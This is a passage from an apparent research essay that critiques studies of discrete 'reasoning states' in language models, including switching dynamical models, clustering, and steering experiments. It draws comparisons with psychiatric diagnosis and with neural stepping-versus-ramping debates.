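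The biotypes seemed useful. Classifiers identified them with 82% to 93% sensitivity and specificity, including in new data. The biotypes also predicted who would benefit from magnetic stimulation of the brain. About four in five patients in one biotype improved, compared with about one in four in another.

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Richard Dinga and colleagues repeated the analysis with 187 Dutch patients. Like Drysdale and colleagues, they found extremely high correlations between brain measurements and symptoms. Three clusters fitted their data best. They then asked how often such results would arise by chance.

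To test the correlations, they shuffled the data to break the link between scans and symptoms, then repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of brain measurements. Shuffled data often produced correlations just as high, so the real ones were not statistically significant. Even 150 random measurements, used to predict a symptom in 187 patients, would appear to explain about 81% of the variation on average. Selecting the most promising measurements from thousands would raise that figure further.

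Dinga and colleagues tested the clusters against data simulated from a single Gaussian distribution. The real cluster scores were not significantly better than the simulated ones. Three clusters were the best way to divide the data into groups, but this result gave no evidence that groups existed.

This does not prove that Drysdale and colleagues were wrong. The Dutch sample was slightly smaller and more varied, and included patients with anxiety disorders. Dinga and colleagues also did not test the prediction about magnetic stimulation. But that prediction could be correct without four separate groups, because patients might respond better the further they lie towards one end of a brain dimension. Researchers could test this by checking whether biotype predicts improvement better than a patient's position on the two continuous dimensions.

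The classifiers' accuracy is also weak evidence for separate groups. Once an algorithm has divided a continuum, another algorithm can learn the borders and apply them accurately to new people. Similarly, a probe that identifies five reasoning clusters with 90% accuracy may only have learned the borders that k-means drew.

### Stable clusters of children with autism or ADHD

Deserno and colleagues studied 434 children, of whom 231 had a main diagnosis of ADHD, 77 had autism and 126 had neither. Parents had completed two questionnaires, which gave seven scores for each child. The researchers wanted to know whether clusters in these scores would describe the children better than their diagnoses did.

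They first trained a large set of decision trees to predict diagnoses from the scores. Two children counted as similar if the trees often sorted them into the same final branch. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group similar children, which produced four large groups and one of just three children. The groups were highly stable. When the researchers repeated the clustering on random subsets containing 80% of the children, the result had a mutual information of 0.93 with the original, out of a maximum of 1.

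Two of the large groups differed mainly in severity. One, mostly children without a diagnosis, scored low on every scale, while the other scored high on every scale. Of the other two large groups, one had mainly ADHD symptoms and the other mainly autistic traits. The four groups therefore don't fit on a single line from mild to severe, but they could be regions of a plane with one axis for ADHD symptoms and one for autistic traits.

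Taxometric tests supported this reading. The average index for each pair of large groups was between 0.34 and 0.36, which favours a continuum. The index was 0.35 for children with ADHD and typical children, 0.76 for children with autism and typical children, and 0.49 for children with ADHD and children with autism. The clusters were highly reproducible even though the tests found no boundaries between them.

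Two weaknesses limit the result. All six comparisons between clusters, and the comparison that made autism look like a category, involved fewer than 300 children, the usual minimum for taxometric analysis. The similarity measure also came from decision trees trained to predict diagnoses, so the clustering was not independent of the diagnoses it might have replaced.

The number of groups also changed in a second sample. Among 219 children from another project, the same method found three groups, which largely matched the three diagnostic labels. Deserno and colleagues describe these groups as very similar to those in the first sample, and the profiles were alike, but a clinician using the method would have counted a different number of types of children in each sample.

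### The case for keeping categories

Doctors often have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, even if the condition is a matter of degree. Suppose that failing to treat someone who needs treatment is four times as harmful as treating someone who doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that a patient needs treatment, a doctor does less expected harm by treating whenever

$$4p > 1 - p ,$$

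which means whenever $p$ is above 20%. This is the best cut for that purpose, although nothing special happens to patients at 20%. If a new drug had fewer side effects, the best cut would be lower.

Toffalini and colleagues make a similar point about ADHD. Impairment rises steadily with symptoms and there is no natural threshold, but severity, risk and the expected benefit of support can still justify a practical one. Likewise, a developer may need to decide whether to stop a language model and make it check its work, and it could be sensible to set a threshold on a continuous measure of doubt.

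The psychologist Peter Zachar calls categories of this sort practical kinds. In his view, psychiatrists choose categories partly to suit their purposes, but a category is useful only if it reflects real patterns, and those patterns may turn out not to exist. A diagnosis that predicted nothing about treatment or outcome would fail as a practical kind. This position suits most reasoning states well. Researchers who adopted it would have to say what a state is for and show that it serves that purpose better than alternatives such as a continuous score.

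*Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, accepts that the DSM's categories have "serious problems". It compares a good diagnosis to a map, which is useful because its structure resembles the territory. Manuals can also combine categories with severity ratings, as *Clusters, lines and webs* describes: the World Health Organization's ICD-11 keeps a category for schizophrenia but replaces its traditional subtypes with ratings for six kinds of symptoms.

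Other conditions may be categories in the full sense. Huntington's disease and Down's syndrome have distinct genetic causes, and nobody proposes to replace them with a scale. Haslam and colleagues also note that many of their candidate categories involve addiction or something like it. They speculate that learning may create categories, as when gambling reinforces itself until a gambler differs in kind from people who gamble occasionally. If this is right, training could in principle create distinct habits of reasoning in a language model, even if its activations vary smoothly in most other ways.

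It may also be a mistake to expect one answer for everyone. *Kinds versus continua* (Denny Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the statistical models used in this dispute. According to Deserno and colleagues' summary, it argues that researchers usually treat the question as having two possible answers, so they count evidence for a category as evidence against a continuum. This leaves out hybrids such as factor mixture models.

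It also leaves out network models, in which symptoms cause each other. For example, poor sleep may lead to fatigue, and fatigue to low mood, which makes sleep worse. If these links are weak, a person's symptoms rise and fall gradually with stress. If they are strong, a little more stress can tip the person into a depression that sustains itself. The same disorder could then be a continuum in one person and a category in another. Two language models could differ in the same way, and pooling their traces would hide the difference.

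### How far the comparison with language models goes

Psychiatrists, like researchers who study reasoning states, have many correlated measurements but cannot directly observe the categories they are looking for. Depressed patients tend to have poor sleep, low energy and low mood. Similarly, a language model's output may combine expressions of doubt about an answer with a return to the question and a repeated calculation. Either set of correlations could come from separate groups, from a continuum or from direct effects of one feature on another.

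Both fields also tend to treat labels as things. The DSM's fourth edition says it does not assume that each disorder is "a completely discrete entity". But Kendell and Jablensky observed that listing a disorder in an official manual, with a precise definition, encourages people to use it as an explanation. A patient's low mood then seems to be caused by depression, even though low mood is part of the definition of depression. Several studies of reasoning states contain similar disclaimers, but these may not stop later researchers from writing that a model backtracked because it entered its "backtracking state".

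Mixed samples are also a problem in studies of reasoning traces. A psychiatrist can aim for a random sample of a country's population, but reasoning traces have no comparable population because researchers choose the problems. If half the problems come from school arithmetic and half from mathematical competitions, the traces may form two groups simply because nobody included problems of medium difficulty. Goudarzi and colleagues clustered each source separately, which avoids mixing the sources but can't show whether the same groups would appear across the full range of difficulty. A better design would choose problems that cover that range evenly and report how the clusters change with the mix.

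Researchers with access to a model's weights can run experiments that psychiatrists can't run on patients. They can restart the model from the same word hundreds of times to see whether the same reasoning state develops again. They can run identical copies on different problems, which avoids the differences in genes and upbringing that complicate studies of patients. They can also change one activation while keeping the text the same. Rare states are also easier to study, because a researcher who needs 1,000 natural examples of backtracking can keep generating traces until she has them, without selecting only the clearest cases.

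These advantages make it easier to test whether a state is a category or a continuum, but the answer may not hold for later models. Psychiatrists have studied depression in millions of people over many decades, whereas developers replace language models within months and may train the next one differently. Researchers would have to retest even a clear result on each new model before relying on it there.

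## Do models switch between states or drift along a continuum?

Some researchers look for reasoning states in how a model's activations change from one sentence to the next. Two studies found that switching between several rules predicts these changes better than a single linear rule. But a smooth process with no states can produce the same result, and neither study compared switching with a smooth nonlinear model on ordinary reasoning traces.

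### What the order of steps can add

K-means and mixture models ignore the order of the data. Wei and colleagues, for example, clustered the steps first and counted transitions afterwards, so the transitions could not affect the cluster boundaries.

If a model has separate states, it should stay in one for several steps and then change abruptly, with its activations moving further when it leaves the state than they usually do within it.

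Persistence alone is weak evidence that a model switches between discrete states, because any slow drift produces long runs when someone divides it into bands. Daily temperatures drift smoothly over a year, but an analyst who calls every day above 10°C "warm" and the rest "cold" will find long runs of each.

Abrupt change is better evidence of distinct states, but whether a change looks abrupt depends on how often researchers record activations. Most record one per sentence, so a gradual change over the thirty or so tokens of a sentence looks like a single jump. Carson and Reisizadeh found that activations move much further between sentences than between tokens, and they regard the small token-level moves as mostly syntax. A drift could produce the same pattern, because many small moves in one direction add up to a large one. Recording the activation at every token around a supposed switch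 would help distinguish a jump from a drift.

### How a switching model works

A switching linear dynamical system models the next compressed activation $z_{t+1}$ as $A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t}$ plus bell-shaped noise, where the hidden state $s_t$ selects the rule. The state itself moves at random between K values:

$$P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij} .$$

The diagonal entries of $T$ are the probabilities of staying in the same state.

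The analyst knows neither the states nor the rules. If she knew which state applied at each step, she could find the rules by ordinary regression. If she knew the rules, she could work out which state probably applied. Expectation-maximisation alternates between these two tasks:

1. Start with a guess at the rules and the transition probabilities.
2. For each step, calculate the probability $\gamma_t(k)$ that state $k$ applied, given the whole trace. A forward pass collects the evidence from earlier steps and a backward pass collects it from later ones.
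3. Refit each rule by regression, weighting every step by $\gamma_t(k)$, so that the new rule minimises $\sum_t \gamma_t(k)\, \lVert z_{t+1} - A_k z_t - b_k \rVert^2$.
4. Set each $T_{ij}$ to the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$, divided by the expected number of moves out of $i$ (including moves from $i$ to itself).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving, or for a fixed number of rounds.

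For example, suppose the first state's rule predicts the next activation with an error of 0.5, and the second state's rule with an error of 1.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both states were equally likely beforehand, the first state gets a probability of 73%, so this step counts mostly towards refitting the first state's rule.

The procedure returns K rules whether or not the data contain K states, just as k-means returns K clusters. Researchers usually judge the result by R², the share of variation in the next activation that the prediction accounts for.

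### Four regimes from eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 traces from eight language models, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, on questions about arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge. The traces contained about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions. They reduced the final-layer activations to 40 dimensions, which captured about half the variance.

A single linear rule fitted to all the data gave an R² of about 0.51. The distribution of its errors had several peaks, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a mixture model to them, which gave four regimes. A switching model with four regimes reached an R² of about 0.68 on held-out traces. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes could be phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, putting an answer together and getting stuck in a loop.

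Not all of this improvement comes from switching. In a separate comparison, the full model scored 0.74, a single-regime model in the same 40 dimensions scored 0.58, and the single linear rule without the 40-dimensional restriction again scored 0.51. The fairest estimate of what the extra regimes add is therefore the difference between 0.58 and 0.74, which is still large.

Hindsight may also inflate the scores. Carson and Reisizadeh describe the regime probabilities as depending only on activations up to the current step, but they compute them with the forward and backward passes, which normally use later steps as well. If later steps were included, the activation being predicted helped select the rule that predicted it. Suppose, for example, that the next value is bell-shaped noise, and an analyst has two constant predictions, one above the average and one below. If she picks the closer one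 after seeing the outcome, she can appear to explain 64% of the variation, although the noise is unpredictable. A fitted switching model would probably inflate its score less, but the error would be in the same direction.

#### Could pooling or filtering create the peaks?

Pooling data from different models can produce several peaks in the prediction errors even if no model switches between states. Suppose one language model's activations move by about +1 at every sentence and another's by about −1. A single rule fitted to both would predict no movement, and its errors would cluster around +1 and −1. A mixture model would find two regimes, but each trace would stay in one of them throughout.

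The regimes that Carson and Reisizadeh found may partly reflect differences between language models. When they fitted the switching model to one language model and tested it on the same model doing a different task, R² was between 0.60 and 0.66. When they tested it on a model from another family, R² fell to between 0.28 and 0.48. The pooled data therefore probably contain several sets of rules. The eight language models' activations also range in length from 2,048 to 8,192 numbers, so pooling them requires lining up their coordinates, and any mismatch could look like a difference between regimes.

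Fits to individual models reached between 0.69 and 0.74 on their own tasks, so the approach does not need pooling to predict well. However, the published results do not compare these figures with those of a single linear rule fitted to the same model. That comparison would be an easy way to test whether the regimes merely identify the language model. Another would be to count how often the regime changes within a trace, because regimes that only identify the model would never change.

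The traces also have only about four moves each, which leaves about three places where a regime could change. They are too short to show a model staying in one state for ten sentences and then leaving it.

Filtering also biases the data against a continuum. Carson and Reisizadeh discarded moves below a minimum size to remove "jitter", but a slow drift would produce exactly these small moves. In one dimension, removing the small values from a bell curve leaves two separate humps, one positive and one negative. In 40 dimensions, the effect depends on how the variation is spread, and is strongest when a few directions account for most of it. Repeating the analysis without the filter would show how much it affects the result.

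### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues ran a larger set of checks, comparing four base models with versions trained for reasoning. They tested the models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of school arithmetic problems, one set of competition mathematics and one of broader academic questions. They analysed each model and problem set separately, which avoids the pooling problem.

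They took the activation at the last token of each sentence and compressed it with CEBRA, a small network. CEBRA learns to place neighbouring sentences from a trace close together, and distant sentences or sentences from other problems further apart. They then fitted switching models with expectation-maximisation and chose the number of states, K, by BIC.

The table shows averages over the four problem sets. "Effective states" gives less weight to states that a model rarely enters. The transition measure is the average distance between a state's transition probabilities and completely even switching:

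$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} \left| T_{ij} - \frac{1}{K} \right| .$$

| Model pair | Effective states, base → reasoning | Probability of staying | Transition measure | Probability of staying minus 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
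| Qwen and QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues regard the rise in the transition measure as their most consistent evidence, because it appears in all four pairs. They interpret it as more differentiated movement between states. But if no other destination has a probability above 1/K, the formula reduces to the probability of staying minus 1/K, which does not measure where the model goes when it leaves a state. The last column calculates this difference, using the effective number of states for K, and matches the measure to within 0.02. The measure therefore rises in the two smaller Qwen models because BIC selection gave them more states, and in the Llama model because that model stayed in each state longer.

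On school arithmetic and competition mathematics, switching between several linear rules raised R² by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single rule, and the gain was larger for the base model than for its reasoning version in all six comparisons. In another analysis, switching models explained less than half of the variation in reasoning models' next activations (24% to 48%), compared with 45% to 65% in base models.

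Other evidence suggests that the states are meaningful. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence with a stage, such as setting up the problem or self-checking. In the smallest reasoning model, one state contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as checking earlier work. Planning and setup sentences were more spread out across several states. The switching model did not use the labels, so this result supports projectibility, at least for doubt and checking. But the same result could occur without a gap between states if sentences expressing doubt lay towards one end of a continuum.

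#### The controls

Harrasse and colleagues tested several ways in which their method might have produced the states.

A state-swap test randomly reassigned the fitted rules among the states 50 times, without changing the rules themselves. R² fell substantially for every model and problem set, with larger drops in later layers. The paper concludes that the states are "genuinely distinct dynamical modes rather than spurious clustering".

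Putting the sentences of each trace in random order before fitting the switching model shortened the average run in one state from 6.12 sentences to 2.14 for the smallest reasoning model on school arithmetic. After shuffling, the switching models did worse than a single linear rule on both arithmetic and competition mathematics. This makes it less likely that hindsight inflated their scores on the sentences in their original order, because choosing rules with hindsight should help even when the order is random.

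The fitting procedure adds a small constant to the expected number of each type of transition. This constant could not have created the persistence, because the published formula adds the same amount to every transition, which pulls the probabilities slightly towards even switching. Changing or removing the constant altered the effective number of states by at most 0.10.

CEBRA places neighbouring sentences close together, which could make states look persistent. Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace. In all 12 comparisons, reasoning models were still more likely than base models to stay in the same state.

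They also restricted the comparison to arithmetic problems that both versions of a model had solved. The 14-billion-parameter base model stayed in one state for an average of 2.86 sentences, and the reasoning version for 8.65. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the amount of progress per sentence might. Reasoning models usually write longer traces, and a model that spreads the same progress over three times as many sentences will stay three times as long in each part of a continuum.

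A check across problem sets is less informative. Harrasse and colleagues fitted four-state models to four problem sets and found similarities of at least 0.85, out of 1, between the transition matrices for three of them. Two matrices can be this similar just because their states are equally persistent. If both models stay in their current state with probability 0.8, but on leaving it one always moves to the same next state and the other moves to any of the remaining three at random, the similarity is still about 0.88.

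### A smooth rule that gives the same results

Suppose the next value is $y = x^2$, where the current value $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same smooth rule applies everywhere, so there are no states.

The best single line is $y = x - 0.17$, and its R² is 0.94. An analyst who cuts the range at 0.5 and fits a line to each half gets

$$y = 0.5x - 0.04 \quad \text{and} \quad y = 1.5x - 0.54 ,$$

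which together give an R² of 0.996. The two lines remove 94% of the error that the single line left, so the second "regime" looks very useful.

The two lines also pass the state-swap test, because each describes a different part of the curve. Choosing at random which line applies to each point lowers R² to about 0.53, and using the wrong line everywhere lowers it to 0.06. But the border at 0.5 exists only because the analyst used two lines. With three, she would have put borders at a third and two thirds and gotten an even better fit.

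The same rule also produces persistence. If a process starts at 0.99 and squares its value at every step, its values are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.72, 0.53, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.01. The first seven belong to the upper line and the last three to the lower one, so an analyst would see a process that stays in one state for seven steps and then switches to another. The largest move, from 0.53 to 0.28, coincides with the supposed switch. Shuffling the values would break up the runs and make the next value unpredictable.

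Better prediction with extra rules and worse prediction after a swap are therefore evidence against a single linear rule, but a smooth nonlinear rule could still produce both results. The next table applies this reasoning to the controls.

| Result | What it counts against | Could a smooth nonlinear rule give it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Several rules predict better than one line | A single linear rule | Yes |
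| Swapping the rules lowers R² | Interchangeable rules | Yes |
| Shuffling shortens the runs and removes the gain | Structure that does not depend on order | Yes |
| Removing the prior changes little | Persistence created by the prior | Yes |
| Random training pairs preserve the difference between base and reasoning models | A difference created by CEBRA's use of neighbouring sentences | Yes |
| The difference remains on problems that both models solved | A difference created by accuracy | Yes, if reasoning models drift more slowly per sentence |

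The controls make it unlikely that the whole result is an artefact of the method, and the activations appear to follow an ordered, nonlinear path. However, none of the controls tests whether that path passes through discrete states.

### Does the drop in persistence reveal the true number of states?

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a visible sign of the right K. Suppose a process really has $K^*$ states and an analyst fits one too many. The extra state can be a clone of an existing one, with the same rule. The data are then exactly as probable as before, but the fitted model can hop back and forth between the clones, which lowers the measured persistence. The drop is

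$$\pi_r \, T_{rr} \, (1 - \bar{\delta}) ,$$

where $\pi_r$ is the share of time that the process spends in the cloned state, $T_{rr}$ is the probability of staying there and $\bar{\delta}$ is the probability of keeping the same clone when it does stay. If the cloned state takes up 40% of the time, has a staying probability of 0.8 and has two equally likely clones, persistence drops by 0.16. Harrasse and colleagues use this result to explain a sharp fall in persistence that they saw when K became too large.

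In the simplest case of steady drift, by contrast, persistence declines gradually as the number of bands increases. A trace of 41 sentences that moves once from one end of a continuum to the other has 40 transitions. The share of transitions that stay within a band is 97.5% with two bands, 92.5% with four and 82.5% with eight.

With noise, however, a smooth rule could also produce a cliff. In the example of $y = x^2$, one line leaves 6% of the variation unexplained, two lines leave 0.4% and three leave less than 0.1%. If random noise contributed another 1%, a third line would improve the fit so little that a modest sample would not be enough to locate it. The third state would then act much like a clone, and persistence could fall sharply between K = 2 and K = 3, even though the rule has no states.

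Researchers could separate these explanations by adding more traces. The cliff should stay at the same K if the states are real, but move to a higher K if the rules are approximating a curve, because a larger sample will reveal finer bends.

### Steering and pruning with the fitted states

In the first of two further experiments with the fitted dynamics, Harrasse and colleagues tried to transplant the dynamics of a reasoning model into its base model. Every 20 tokens, they identified the base model's current state, found the most likely next state in the reasoning model and nudged the base model's activation in the direction the corresponding rule predicted.

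They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, the two base models solved 22% to 60% of these problems in eight new attempts, depending on the model and problem set. The researchers take this as evidence that the recovered dynamics affect reasoning.

The base model scores zero in this comparison because the problems were chosen from those it had failed eight times in a row. Some of the improvement with nudges may therefore be luck. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, but a 57% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight new attempts. Running the base model eight more times on these problems without nudges would show how much of the improvement is luck.

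The nudges may also depend little on switching. Reasoning models stay in their current state about 80% of the time, so the most likely next state is usually the current one. The method therefore mostly pushed the base model further along the rule for the state it was already in. A smooth model of the reasoning model's dynamics could supply similar nudges.

The second experiment tested PrefixGuard, a procedure that uses the states to discard unpromising solutions. It generates four partial solutions, scores them partly by how much time they spend in states that had often led to wrong answers, and continues the best one. It then generates some additional solutions and selects an answer. PrefixGuard was more accurate than taking the most common answer from several complete solutions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points and the largest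 was 12.5. In the remaining combination, it was 2.1 points less accurate.

This is useful evidence that the fitted dynamics can help predict whether a solution will succeed. But the score also includes a continuous measure of reasoning quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much the states themselves contribute. Replacing the state labels with positions along a few continuous dimensions would test whether dividing the activations into states helps.

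### The missing comparison

The most informative test would fit a switching model and a smooth nonlinear model of about the same flexibility to the same traces, then score both on new ones. Carson and Reisizadeh's four rules contain 6,560 adjustable numbers in 40 dimensions. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 80 units has 6,520, and it can represent a curved rule with no borders between states.

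The switching model and the smooth model should both predict each activation from earlier activations only, so that neither benefits from hindsight. The switching model also has a memory, because its estimate of the current state depends on earlier steps. The smooth model should therefore have one too, such as a hidden variable that changes gradually and could represent something like confidence.

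If the smooth model predicted as well as the switching model, the switching model's success would be no reason to infer states. If the switching model predicted clearly better than the smooth one, that would be much better evidence for states than predicting better than a straight line.

Carson and Reisizadeh came close to this test in a case study of misinformation. They led Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B through traces of about 50 sentences, inserting misleading prompts at set points in some of them. They compared a three-regime switching model with a gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network that is nonlinear and has a memory. The paper's table gives an R² of 0.72 for switching and 0.48 for the network on Llama, and 0.69 and 0.46 on Gemma. (The text puts the network at 0.57 to 0.58, which still favours switching.)

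This is the best evidence for switching in either paper, but the researchers caused the sudden changes by inserting prompts, so the results may not apply to a model that is reasoning undisturbed. The switching model may also have used later steps, which would have given it an advantage over the recurrent network. And a recurrent network can do worse because it is poorly trained or the wrong size, rather than because the process has states.

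Surrogate data would help with this last problem. A surrogate series is a null model for data with an order in time. Researchers could:

1. fit the smooth model to the real traces
2. simulate new traces from it, with the same starting points, lengths and amount of noise
3. put the simulated traces through the whole procedure, including the compression, the fitting and the choice of K
4. compare the number of states, the persistence, the gain in R² and the loss after swapping with the values from the real traces.

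If the simulated traces also gave five persistent states and a large loss after swapping, finding the same results in the real traces would not be evidence of states. The researchers should also simulate traces from the fitted switching model, to check that their comparison can detect states when they exist. Shuffled sentences are a much weaker surrogate because they have no order, so both a switching process and a smooth drift will differ from them.

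Theories that start from a continuum also need testing. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) model reasoning as a path over a continuous surface. They assume that the number of ways to express a reasoning step grows exponentially with the number of tokens, and infer that possible reasoning states become so densely packed that they are effectively continuous. However, many wordings could densely fill several separate regions and leave the space between them empty. Their argument is a reason to use continuous mathematics, but it does not show that a model's activations lack separate states.

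### Steps or ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about neurons in LIP, part of the parietal cortex. When monkeys decide which way a cloud of dots is moving, these neurons' firing rates, averaged over many trials, gradually rise or fall before the decision. Many researchers took these ramps as a sign that the brain was accumulating evidence. But the average would also rise smoothly if a neuron jumped from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a different moment on each trial.

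In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) compared two models of how neurons' firing rates change within individual trials. In one model, the firing rate jumped once, and in the other it drifted noisily until it reached a limit. The stepping model better described most of the neurons.

Critics objected to the particular models. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains...”*, argued that the conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause*, argued that flaws in the drifting model had biased the comparison towards steps. Latimer and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “single-trial spike trains...”*, replied that these points did not affect their finding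 about which of two standard models described the spikes better.

The stepping model won the comparison, but it was tested against only one version of drift. In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, Zoltowski (2019) extended both models and found that a nonlinear ramp accounted for about as many neurons as steps did. For many neurons, the best-fitting ramp was so noisy that it was hard to distinguish from a series of jumps. Harrasse and colleagues' switching models have so far beaten only a linear rule, so a comparison with a more flexible alternative could change their result too.

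Later researchers made progress by testing predictions on which the two accounts differ. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes an attempt to classify dopamine signals before mice moved as either ramps or steps. Model comparison was ambiguous, with about half of the trials assigned to each category. The researchers then measured when the signal crossed a series of thresholds. A step crosses low and high thresholds at almost the same time, whereas a ramp crosses the higher ones later. This and two other lines of evidence favoured ramps. Researchers could apply the same test to language models by measuring a "checking" signal at every token.

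Recording more neurons at once also helped. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* combines the activity of many LIP neurons into one signal for each trial and reports that this signal behaves like noisy accumulation of evidence. The researchers chose the combination that best matched a straight ramp, which could have favoured that answer, but they point out that the fit did not assume an underlying diffusing signal.

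A system can also switch between states at one level and drift at another. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* uses a computer simulation to examine how individual neurons might jump between low and high activity while the population's activity ramps up, because the neurons jump at different times. Similarly, single directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might switch on abruptly during a sentence while the language model's full activation drifts smoothly, because different directions switch on at different tokens. Finding switching in the single directions would then be consistent with finding drift in the full activation.

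## What do interventions and predictions add?

Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether a reasoning state affects what the model does next. Some of these experiments have found an effect, but this doesn't show that the states are separate categories, because researchers can also get an effect by moving activations along a continuum. Another test is whether the states predict new outcomes. Labels for reasoning behaviours predict correct answers to some extent, but it is unclear whether they predict them better than continuous scores would.

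### Why steering also works on a continuum

If a model often corrects itself after its activations enter a "doubt" cluster, hard problems may be causing both. Asking the model to use a different approach, as Goudarzi and colleagues did, cannot rule out that explanation, because a new prompt changes the text as well as the activations. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. If the steered model corrects itself more often than an unsteered copy, the added vector caused the difference.

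The researchers also have to check that the vector does only what they intended. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief about anger.

Even a perfectly targeted vector would not settle whether the states are separate categories. An experimenter who gives half of her volunteers four drinks will find that alcohol clearly slows reactions. But reactions slow a little with each drink, and there is no gap between sober and drunk people in the general population. Similarly, a "doubt" vector could increase self-correction in a model whose doubt varies smoothly.

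### Steering a base model with 5 to 15 categories

The most ambitious intervention on reasoning states comes from Venhoff and colleagues (ICML 2026), who asked what a base model, one not specially trained to reason, lacks compared with its reasoning version.

To find categories, the researchers had nine reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from a test covering many subjects, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained small sparse autoencoders that could use at most three directions per sentence. Language models named the categories and scored each list, but people agreed only moderately with the scores (about 0.45 to 0.52 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on the names was better. A person who labelled 15 categories without seeing the machine-generated names gave eight the same meaning and six a partly matching one.

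The 93.3% match between random seeds comes from one of the nine models. The researchers trained its 15-direction dictionary five times. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But they report that similarities between different categories were often close to 1. If that was true of the dictionaries in this test, a direction could have matched almost any direction in the other run. Publishing the similarities between unmatched directions would show how strict the test was.

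To turn the categories into interventions, Venhoff and colleagues:

1. fed a reasoning model's solutions to the base model and marked each token where the base model would have written something else
2. assigned each marked token to the category whose direction was most active in the reasoning model
3. trained one vector per category, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

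They then had the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, they added the vector for the reasoning model's current category to the base model's activation. They call this combination a hybrid model and measure how much of the gap in accuracy it recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}} .$$

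The table shows the results for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
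| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's solutions. Recovery averaged about 76% across three sets of mathematical problems for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distillation, but its published results average about 8.5% for the four distilled models and reach 11% only if QwQ-32B is included.

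Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their method may simply have found worse vectors for the distilled models.

The reinforcement learning result is good evidence for part of the causal claim. Steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens made the base models much more accurate. But the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, so the higher accuracy doesn't establish that a "checking" vector makes the base model check its work.

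### Would another partition have worked as well?

Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of their method in four control experiments, using the reinforcement-learning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both. Using the vector of a randomly chosen category recovered 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models worse than the base model, at −28% and −13%. Keeping only the learned strengths also gave no benefit. Steering at random positions gave −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger.

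These controls show that the choice of category matters once the vectors have been trained, but not that these categories are better than another set, because mixing up vectors trained on arbitrary categories would also hurt performance.

Suppose the ideal pushes at different positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no groups. A researcher cuts this range into five equal bands and gives every position the average push for its band. This removes 96% of the squared error left by using a single push for all positions. Giving each position the average push of a randomly chosen band would nearly double that error. But cutting the range at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and recalculating the averages would still remove 95% of it.

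A fair test would train new vectors on another partition of the same size, and none of the four controls does this. The partition could come from k-means clusters, cuts in random directions, or groups based on a sentence's position in the trace. Researchers could also replace the categories with a continuous blend of the same number of vectors. If these alternatives also recovered about 76%, the original categories would be useful but not unique.

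Another analyst might draw some of the published categories differently. The categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B include both "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Performing Calculations". One of the smallest model's ten categories, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", seems to follow the subject of the questions more than a type of reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, two categories accounted for about 99% of the steering on competition problems.

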